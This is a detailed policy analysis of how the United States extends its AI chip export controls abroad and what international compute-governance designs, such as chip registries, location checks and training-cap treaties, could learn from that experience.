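The United States can write rules for AI chips on its own that bind companies in other countries, because nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology at some stage. For example, a Malaysian company that buys an advanced AI chip made in Taiwan has to follow the November 2026 rule, although Malaysia had no vote on it. But the United States needs other countries to catch violations on their territory and to keep China from buying the machines and memory it would need to make competitive chips.

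### How American law follows a chip

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a data-center operator in Johor buys the server. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under US law. The rule has different versions for different goods and buyers. In the version for AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets conditions on how the chip was made, what kind of chip it is and where it is going.

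A chip meets the condition on how it was made if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, such as the programs engineers use to lay out circuits. It also meets the condition if any essential equipment in the factory was a direct product of American technology, even if a foreign company built that equipment. BIS counts testing machines as essential, so a single tester can be enough. The chip, or the computer containing it, must also be on BIS's list of advanced AI hardware. Finally, someone involved in the sale must know that it is "destined to any location worldwide", a condition that covers every destination.

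A chip can meet all these conditions and still not need a license, because BIS sets license requirements separately, by destination, buyer and use. The server bound for Johor needs a license because Malaysia is on the November 2026 list, unless the buyer is American-owned, but the same server normally wouldn't need one if it were going to Warsaw. If the Johor operator later sends its server to Thailand, that is a reexport, and if it sells the server to another company in Johor, that is a transfer within the country. Either can require a new license, even if neither company has ever dealt with an American company.

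Fudan University describes an American rule, General Prohibition Ten, that bars anyone who knows a controlled item was part of a violation from further dealings in it. A repair company in Johor could therefore break American law by fixing a server it knew was smuggled, even if it had no part in the smuggling.

Until January 2025, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covered only goods going to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A chip that TSMC made for a Malaysian buyer generally fell outside it. BIS made the scope worldwide in the AI Diffusion Rule and kept it worldwide in November 2026, when it rescinded most of the rest of that rule. As a result, BIS can require licenses for another country by adding it to a list, without first extending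 US law to the chips going there.

BIS also narrowed an exemption that November. Foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts are normally exempt from US export controls. Morrison Foerster notes that a company can no longer use this exemption for a server if it knows the chips inside will go to a data center that rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

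The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a foreign company or cut off its supply of chips, but it needs the host government's consent to inspect a site abroad, such as a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia. US export controls can also fail when a manufacturer tries to comply with them, as they did when TSMC made dies for Huawei's Ascend chips.

### What Washington controls, and what it doesn't

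American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. Two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market for chip-design software together with Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Three of the five largest makers of chip-factory equipment are American, and even the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use a light source built in San Diego. Making an H100 currently requires at least some of this technology, so Washington can deny a buyer the best chips without anyone else's agreement.

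A country acting alone can move quickly. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's first AI chip controls took full effect within two weeks of publication in October 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for such controls, usually revises its list once a year, and all 42 members, including Russia, have to agree.

American companies can't build an AI chip by themselves. They depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, Japanese toolmakers, and the South Korean companies that make most of the high-bandwidth memory. American law formally applies to these companies, but they also answer to their own governments. If Japan and the Netherlands stopped withholding chipmaking tools from China, Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule more broadly, but the Carnegie Endowment thought that would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

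Enforcement also depends on foreign officials, such as Malaysia's customs officers. The United States is therefore better at refusing to supply known buyers than at finding hidden ones or stopping China from making its own chips.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. After CoCom closed, a larger group of countries that included Russia founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded in the 1970s after India's first nuclear test showed that a country could use civilian nuclear imports to make a bomb.

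| | CoCom, 1950–1994 | Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end: most of NATO, Japan and Australia | 42, including Russia but not China or Taiwan | 48, including Russia and China |
| Decision rule | Unanimity on the list and on exceptions to it | Consensus on the list; each member decides its own sales | Consensus on guidelines; each member decides its own sales |
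| Enforcement | National authorities, under American pressure | National authorities | National authorities, with international inspectors at buyers' nuclear sites |
| Record | Slowed Soviet access to technology, with some serious leaks | A long common list, but little agreement on new technology since 2022 | Made nuclear equipment harder to buy, but smugglers worked through countries outside the group |

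The need for unanimity had nearly opposite effects in CoCom and Wassenaar. It let any CoCom government block another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members can't stop each other's sales, but any one of them can block an addition to the list. Adding today's AI chips would therefore require the agreement of Russia, which is a member and one of the countries the United States most wants to keep from getting them.

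CoCom, the Cold War group through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, had no treaty or inspectors. It worked as well as it did because its members feared the Soviet Union, traded fairly little with it and mostly relied on American military protection. Even so, in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The US Congress punished both companies, and Japan tightened its export law. A similar group restricting exports to China would be harder to hold together, because China is the largest trading partner of both Japan and South Korea.

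The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a different weakness, which is that its rules don't cover exports from countries outside it. In the early 2000s, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had parts for uranium centrifuges made in a Malaysian factory and shipped through Dubai to Libya. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group. A group made up only of countries that supply AI chips would have the same weakness.

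### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

Export controls on chipmaking machines are the best modern example of cooperation under pressure. In 2018, American officials began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced model, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government withheld the license in 2019, which it could do because these machines were already on the Wassenaar list. ASML kept selling China its older immersion machines, which use a longer wavelength but can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory repeats some printing steps.

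In October 2022, BIS barred American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese chip factories and restricted American citizens from helping them. The companies complained that foreign rivals would take their customers. The following January, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington but published no text. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target.

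The US government still wanted to stop sales of some older immersion machines. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over those with any American content if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. It exempted machines from countries that already had them on their own control lists, which included Japan but not the Netherlands. According to BIS's regulations, the Netherlands listed them on 9 September 2024, nearly two years after the first American controls. ASML could then apply to the Dutch government for a license instead of to the US government.

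In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American export controls to many more foreign-made chipmaking tools. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the main license requirement because they had controls of their own.

Washington got what it wanted after years of diplomacy, restrictions on its own companies and a threat to apply its law to foreign ones. But it had to accept exceptions, because neither ally would stop its companies from servicing machines already in China. The delay also gave Chinese factories time to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. In July 2023, within days of the Dutch government publishing its rule, China retaliated by announcing that exports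 of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licenses.

The controls had some effect despite the delay, because SMIC's lack of the best machines is one reason Huawei makes so few good AI chips. It's unclear whether the Dutch gave in to pressure or were persuaded. They have their own security concerns about China, but they listed the older machines only after BIS had claimed authority over those machines, which suggests that the legal threat helped.

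### Proposals for a smaller club

In 2022 Kevin Wolf, who had overseen export licensing in the Obama administration, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a successor to CoCom. Close allies that produce key technologies would agree on export controls for purposes that the existing groups were never meant to serve. For AI chips, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together control most of the supply. Unlike in Wassenaar, Russia would have no veto and Taiwan would be a member.

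BIS tried a looser form of coordination in September 2024, when it published controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment and waived the license requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Each government acts under its own law, so this needs no treaty or vote. The waiver gives governments a reason to join, but they can leave as easily as they joined.

Any such club would have to settle who bears the cost. When China can't buy a restricted machine, ASML or Tokyo Electron loses the sale. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that need American permission to import equipment. Their governments might reasonably ask for guaranteed access to AI chips in return. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given all four foreign suppliers that access by placing them in the top tier. The November 2026 rule offers them less, because it reserves its exemption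 for American-owned companies.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia as the first signatories alongside the United States, while The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* also includes Israel. The Netherlands, home to ASML, took part without signing, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, only observed. The European Commission signed for the whole European Union in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) put the membership at 24 countries.

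The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the State Department had always presented the project as more about AI than about semiconductors. Some Indian commentators, however, saw it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The declaration is loosely worded: in the copy published by the Lithuanian government, the members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology and "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export rules. Neither passage entitles a member to chips or to a say over another member's sales.

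Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, described it as an effort against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. The ten members proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the declaration imposed no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that it left open how the members would carry out their commitments.

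Signing did not exempt anyone from American controls. Singapore was among the ten, and in a press release dated the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule requiring licenses for Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and their buyers still need licenses.

The project most relevant to smuggling is a cargo-checking system that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to identify risky ones and speed up the rest. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the system, which would start in Panama, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money. The system would have to operate well beyond Panama to catch shipments like those in the Super Micro case.

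American officials say Pax Silica is "not about isolating others". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle". The signatories have so far promised too little to test either description.

### China's draft controls

China is building a unilateral system too. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalog of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure. It also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked components.

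China's draft export controls cover technology rather than finished chips, and they do not rank countries. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) relays the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. Officials could still treat countries differently when they decide individual applications. The rules are already having some effect, because exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

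Under China's draft rules, a Chinese company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology in a foreign data center, but not to let foreigners use the model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long took a similar approach. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS did not treat foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they could not download the software. In November 2026, BIS moved away from this approach for large rentals of computing power.

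A data center in Johor could therefore need American permission for its chips and Chinese permission for the model running on them. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

China has also tried to copy the American method of controlling goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licenses for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, China agreed to suspend the requirement for a year. Other countries that make essential inputs could do the same, and selling a chip might then require permission from several governments.

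### Does control over foreign companies wear out?

There are two ways it could. Foreign governments could refuse to let their companies obey, or the companies could stop using American technology.

Allies that refuse to follow American export controls can get them lifted quickly. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain and France ordered their companies to honor their contracts, and the United States lifted the ban that November. No government outside China has yet ordered its companies to ignore the AI chip controls. The allies wanted the pipeline, but most of them have little to gain from helping China get Nvidia chips. They might react differently to limits on their own purchases. Fudan University argued that the inspections in the withdrawn March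 2026 draft would in effect have turned European and Southeast Asian data centers into American "enclaves".

Designing out American technology takes longer. In 1999 the United States began to license exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, and a single American part could bring a foreign satellite under the rules. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites it advertised as free of American parts, including to Chinese customers. American officials later concluded that some of them contained controlled American components. Congress allowed looser controls in 2013, after American manufacturers had complained for years about lost sales.

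AI chips are much harder to free from American law than satellites. A chipmaker would have to replace its design software and every essential machine in its factory that derives from American technology. The December 2024 rules can cover a foreign-made tool just because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. Even if a Japanese toolmaker removed every American part from a machine, the rules could still apply because of a controller chip made in Taiwan.

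China is the only country known to be trying to replace the whole supply chain. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 components affected by American sanctions. American policy gave other Chinese companies reason to do the same. In May 2025, the Commerce Department told the main chip-design software companies to stop supplying China without a license, which showed Chinese chip designers that they could lose their software without warning. The department reversed the order in early July as part of a trade truce.

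There is no well-documented case of a company in Europe, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan redesigning an AI chip or a factory to escape American law. This is only moderate evidence that none is trying, because a company that still needed American suppliers would have good reason to keep such a project quiet.

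## What an international system for governing AI compute can take from the episode

A government may want to control AI computing power to keep itself and its allies ahead of their rivals, or to limit dangerous AI development everywhere, including at home. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly served the first aim, although people also cite it as a model for the second. A system that worked for one aim would need different limits and members to work for the other.

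### Staying ahead and limiting danger

In December 2024, a month before the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of control", in which the most advanced AI technology would stay within a small group of American allies. This aim outlasted the caps. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended building data centers with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

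Such a strategy can limit dangers from outside the club, such as a terrorist group that wants a model's help in designing a weapon, but it does nothing about dangers from the club's own developers. If an American company lost control of a model in Texas, the model could do as much damage in Warsaw as in Dallas, and a cap on Polish chip purchases would not protect either city.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American company could have trained a model of any size in the United States without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS could not have required licenses for domestic training by amending the rule, because export law mainly gives it power over goods and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. Congress would have had to pass a new law first. The rule's limits on validated companies also encouraged them to build their largest clusters in the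 United States, where BIS could not control what they trained.

The politics would be as hard as the law. American officials would have to ask their own developers to give up part of the lead that the controls had protected, and governments that had accepted caps would have only Washington's promise that it would ever do so. Defenders of a lead can reply that it gives a country time to stop and test its models, which it wouldn't have with a rival close behind. That is plausible, but BIS did not require any developer to use the lead this way.

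Some parts of the rule could serve either aim. BIS had a common measure of computing power, security standards for data centers and a reporting system. It would also have had to learn how much compute the big American cloud companies owned in the United States in order to apply the rule's percentages. An international inspector would need the same figures.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for controlling compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), eleven months before the rule. They argued that because officials can count chips and withhold them, governments could use compute to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. The possibilities they listed included changing the overall pace of AI progress and pooling compute in a joint international project. BIS attempted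 neither and mostly redistributed chips between countries. A system meant to limit danger everywhere would also have to inspect or slow some development in the leading countries.

### Whom to bind and what to count

BIS set limits for countries, companies and data centers at the same time, and each type of limit had a weakness. The country cap applied regardless of how people used the chips. Company limits work only if officials know who owns the chips, and in Malaysia they often don't.

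A data center is easier to regulate than a company because it can't register under a new name in another country, and inspectors can visit it. BIS moved in this direction in November 2026, when it applied its limit on Chinese customers to the data center and counted linked sites as one. But the government of the country where a data center is located can refuse to let inspectors in. An international system would therefore probably need countries to sign an agreement with rules that their data centers must follow.

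Officials then have to choose what to count. Counting chips is easiest, and BIS solved the problem of comparing old chips with new ones by using total processing performance (TPP). Cluster size is closer to what matters for training, but a smaller cluster can do the same work if it runs longer. At the rates used earlier, 50,000 H100s take 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 take about 290 days. Limiting cluster size alone therefore slows developers but doesn't stop those willing to wait.

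The number of operations in a training run is even more closely related to the danger, but usually only the developer and the operator know it. BIS used that measure for model weights and relied largely on companies to report honestly. An inspector who doesn't trust the developer needs some way to find out what the chips were doing.

### Thresholds that move in opposite directions

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. A cap meant to keep other countries a fixed distance behind would have to grow as fast, from 50,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million in three years. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models would have to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 4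 × 10²⁴ after three years.

A fixed cap like BIS's becomes less suitable over time for both purposes, because one requires raising the limit and the other requires lowering it. Anyone who borrows the design therefore has to decide which purpose it serves. A cap can be raised by formula, but lowering a danger threshold takes more judgment, because somebody has to test what models of a given size can do and persuade governments to restrict developers the rules didn't previously cover.

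### Who decides, and what members receive

BIS alone decided which countries went in each tier. An international system could instead let its members vote, or let an agency decide by published criteria, which would meet more of the ordinary tests of fairness. Voting could let a single member block a decision, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Sastry and colleagues warned that controlling compute could concentrate power. Whoever grants and withholds chips gains influence over every company and government that needs them, and could use it to win a trade dispute or punish a critic. An international agency could abuse this power too. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, controlling compute only for risks that justify acting in advance, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology, and giving those affected substantive and procedural protections.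 BIS exempted small orders and planned yearly reviews, but did much less to protect the countries it ranked.

One idea in their paper is to divide the power to approve risky training runs among several parties. For example, a large cluster could start a run only after receiving digital approvals from three of five governments. No single government could then approve or block a run. Engineers would have to build chips that enforce this reliably, and the five governments would have to agree on what counts as risky.

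Countries also need a reason to join, and the AI Diffusion Rule gave those in the middle tier little reason to. Chips work as a reward only if countries outside the system can't get them, and only while the system's members control the supply. If Huawei one day had millions of chips to export, a government that disliked the system's terms could buy from Huawei instead. To last, a system would need to offer something more, such as a vote on the rules or help with testing models.

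### Registries, inspections and customer checks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It divides verification into three tasks: tracking every new chip into a monitored data center, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and checking that monitored chips are used within the rules. It considers only what is technically possible, not cost, law or national pride.

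Seven of the eight proposals include a chip registry. The factory would record each chip's identity, and every later owner would report its sale, move or destruction. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones because they pass through a few factories and packaging plants. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million AI chips. Researchers had matched 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

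Chips smuggled into China would be among the hardest to register. To declare them, the Chinese government would have to admit that its companies had bought them through front companies, and some of the owners may not want even the government to know about them. American export controls, meant to keep the United States ahead, created the reason to hide these chips and so have made a later agreement with China harder to check.

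Satellites can help find undeclared sites, but only large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller data centers look much like other buildings. They concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Seven of the eight proposals also include on-site inspectors. The number needed depends heavily on the threshold, as the rough estimates used earlier for American export officers show. Suppose each site gets two visits a year, each taking one inspector ten working days. If all of the world's 32 million H100-equivalents were in sites of 10,000, about 290 inspectors could cover the 3,200 sites. If they were in sites of 100, the 320,000 sites would need 29,000 inspectors. The true numbers would be lower because most compute is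 in much larger data centers, but a low threshold would still require something other than visits.

An inspector also has to find out what the chips have been used for. In one method, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and declares the training data and program. The inspector picks one interval at random, reruns it on trusted machines and checks whether the result matches the saved copy. A false declaration would probably produce a different model. Other proposals rely on sealed devices that measure a cluster's power use and network traffic, or on security features inside the chip.

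*Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Rerunning part of a training run tests whether a declaration is correct, but can't reveal a second cluster that the country never declared. The paper therefore combines chip features and monitoring devices with methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers, so that a country trying to cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. When the paper appeared in July 2025, many of the technical methods still needed to be built or tested against attacks.

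Customer identification is the most familiar method, since banks already do it, but only two of the eight proposals include it. A cloud company would verify who its customers are, who owns them and perhaps what they are running. BIS's November 2026 rule already gives operators a strong reason to do this, because they need to know whether a customer's ultimate parent is Chinese. Operators can start now by checking company records and passports. But they lose business when they refuse customers, and a front company that deceived Nvidia's compliance staff could also deceive a small data center in Johor.

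### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a timed signal. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is within about 500 kilometers of the server and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method fails if someone copies the secret key out of the chip, and a slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow.

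Eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined excludes consumer hardware, does not require remote "kill switches" and puts off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

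The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision, which gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips when companies export them or transfer them abroad. The secretary can choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that operators can prepare for audits unless the audits are random or come at very short notice. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection. As worded, the provision would also not cover chips already in foreign data centers until somebody exported or sold them again.

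The industry disputed that location checks were ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also notes that trade associations want proof that the checks work at global scale before they will accept the requirement, although the requirement is what would produce that proof.

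Nvidia then settled part of the argument by announcing on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in the Epoch AI data. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, 2026), and a new compliance chief will report to its chief executive and board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*,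 2026).

This is progress for a company whose top lawyer had compared its chips to Toyota trucks. But Nvidia is checking its own customers, and its requirement does not apply to chips from other makers. A government that distrusts the United States would be very unlikely to accept an American chip company as its inspector.

In early December the bill was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval they needed. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had yet to release the final text or vote on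 it.

Location checks are well suited to keeping chips away from a rival, but they cannot show whether a chip in an approved building is training a dangerous model. Foster plans to propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to have a license to operate and to prove that they have one before connecting. An international agreement could use the same technology to enforce limits on training, but whoever issued the licenses could then stop computers around the world. Sastry and colleagues warned about this kind of concentrated power.

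### Three proposed designs

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes creating an international inspectorate and making chip imports depend on its approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would cap training runs in every member country, including the United States and China.

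| | Chips for Peace | International AI Agency | Training-cap treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be bound | Member states, which regulate their own developers | States that want to import advanced chips | All members, starting with the United States and China |
| Main limit | Domestic safety rules for frontier AI | Domestic rules that the agency certifies | 10²⁴ operations for training, 10²³ for later modification |
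| What members receive | A share of AI's benefits | Access to advanced chips | Assurance that rivals have stopped too |
| What happens to outsiders | No access to chips or cloud computing | No imports of advanced chips | No access to chips or cloud computing |
| China's place | Outside at first | Could join if certified | Joint leader |

### A club that shares the benefits

O'Keefe, who cowrote Sastry and colleagues' paper, took the name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to promote peaceful nuclear technology while reducing its dangers. Members of the club would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to protect the public, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and using controls on chips and cloud computing to stop nonmembers from undercutting the first two commitments.

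Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the club would rely on control of the chip supply, but it would require more of the countries that have that control. American developers would face safety rules at home, and the sharing commitment would give countries like Kenya something to gain. The shared portion need not be large. If the club reserved 5 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026, it would have 1.15 million to distribute, equal to 23 of the rule's standard country caps.

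The main objection is that nobody could hold the United States to its commitments. If it broke them, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle withhold supplies that American chip companies need, but they rely on the United States for defense and would be very reluctant to do so. The club would also leave out China, which would have more reason to build its own chips and would be free to train whatever it could. Supporters can answer that a small group could agree sooner than a large one, and that the terms could attract others later. The terms probably could attract Brazil or India, but China would want a part in writing them.

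### An inspectorate with chips as the reward

In the second design, each country would first pass its own law on frontier AI. An International AI Agency would align these laws, monitor how governments enforced them and certify the regimes that met its standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that produce advanced chips would refuse to export them to any state without a certificate. The agency would mainly check regulators, who would check developers, so it would need fewer staff than a body that approved every training run.

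Such a system would correct several faults that the episode exposed. Malaysia would know what it had to do to get chips, and an agency, rather than a rival or a patron, would decide whether it had done so. The same test would apply to Portugal and Germany.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on access to chips as a key reason for states to take part, but this would work better on some states than others. The United States gets most of its AI chips from factories in Taiwan, so in principle it could be denied them, but Taiwan could not easily refuse to supply the country it most depends on for its security. The IAEA has a similar limit, since the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Copying that arrangement would leave the most advanced AI developers with the lightest inspection.

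China might gain more from certification than any other country, because it could then import the chips its companies now smuggle or rent. Many American officials would reject the design for the same reason. They want to keep those chips from the Chinese army, and a certificate showing that China regulates civilian use safely wouldn't reassure them. A government trying to stay ahead of China also can't offer it the same chips it offers its allies.

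### A treaty with China on training runs

The draft treaty goes furthest toward limiting danger everywhere. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before they know how to do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold BIS used for model weights. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. People could keep using the models they have. The drafters accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they think members could stop large modifications to them.

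Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and the coalition's technical staff could see the data used in monitored training runs, subject to restrictions. The drafters draw on older treaties as precedents, such as the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the ships its members would scrap. A list could similarly name data centers.

The low threshold makes hidden chips a serious problem. At the rates used earlier, 100 H100s (about a dozen servers) would perform 10²³ operations in 29 days, and no satellite could find them. One percent of the chips thought to have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 6,600 H100-equivalents, could reach 10²⁴ in under five days. Koopmanschap and Barten, who base their own model of a control system on this treaty, answer that members would have to find hidden chips only once, because tracking from the factory would keep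 new ones from disappearing. That is a good answer for the long run, as old chips wear out and become outdated, but it is less reassuring for the first few years.

A cap on training is also imprecise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that much of the danger may come from modifying or running models after their main training, and that better methods will allow dangerous runs with less and less compute. The paper says a cap still has some value during a tense race, because slowing the largest runs could leave more time for safety work. The drafters of the treaty would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use compute because inspectors can measure it in advance.

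The hardest objection is political. The United States would give up the lead that its chip policy exists to protect, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* replies that Washington and Moscow competed for nuclear dominance for decades and still signed arms control agreements that benefited both. That precedent shows rivals can agree, but it is less clear that they could agree to limit AI. Nuclear weapons earn no revenue, while a country that stops training larger models gives up income as well as military power. Both governments would probably accept that loss only if they feared advanced AI more than each other.

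### Where the Manchester Compact fits

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

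- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham clearly wants to limit danger everywhere. He warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. That risk comes first from the leading developers, most of which are American. Britain's AI Security Institute had advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

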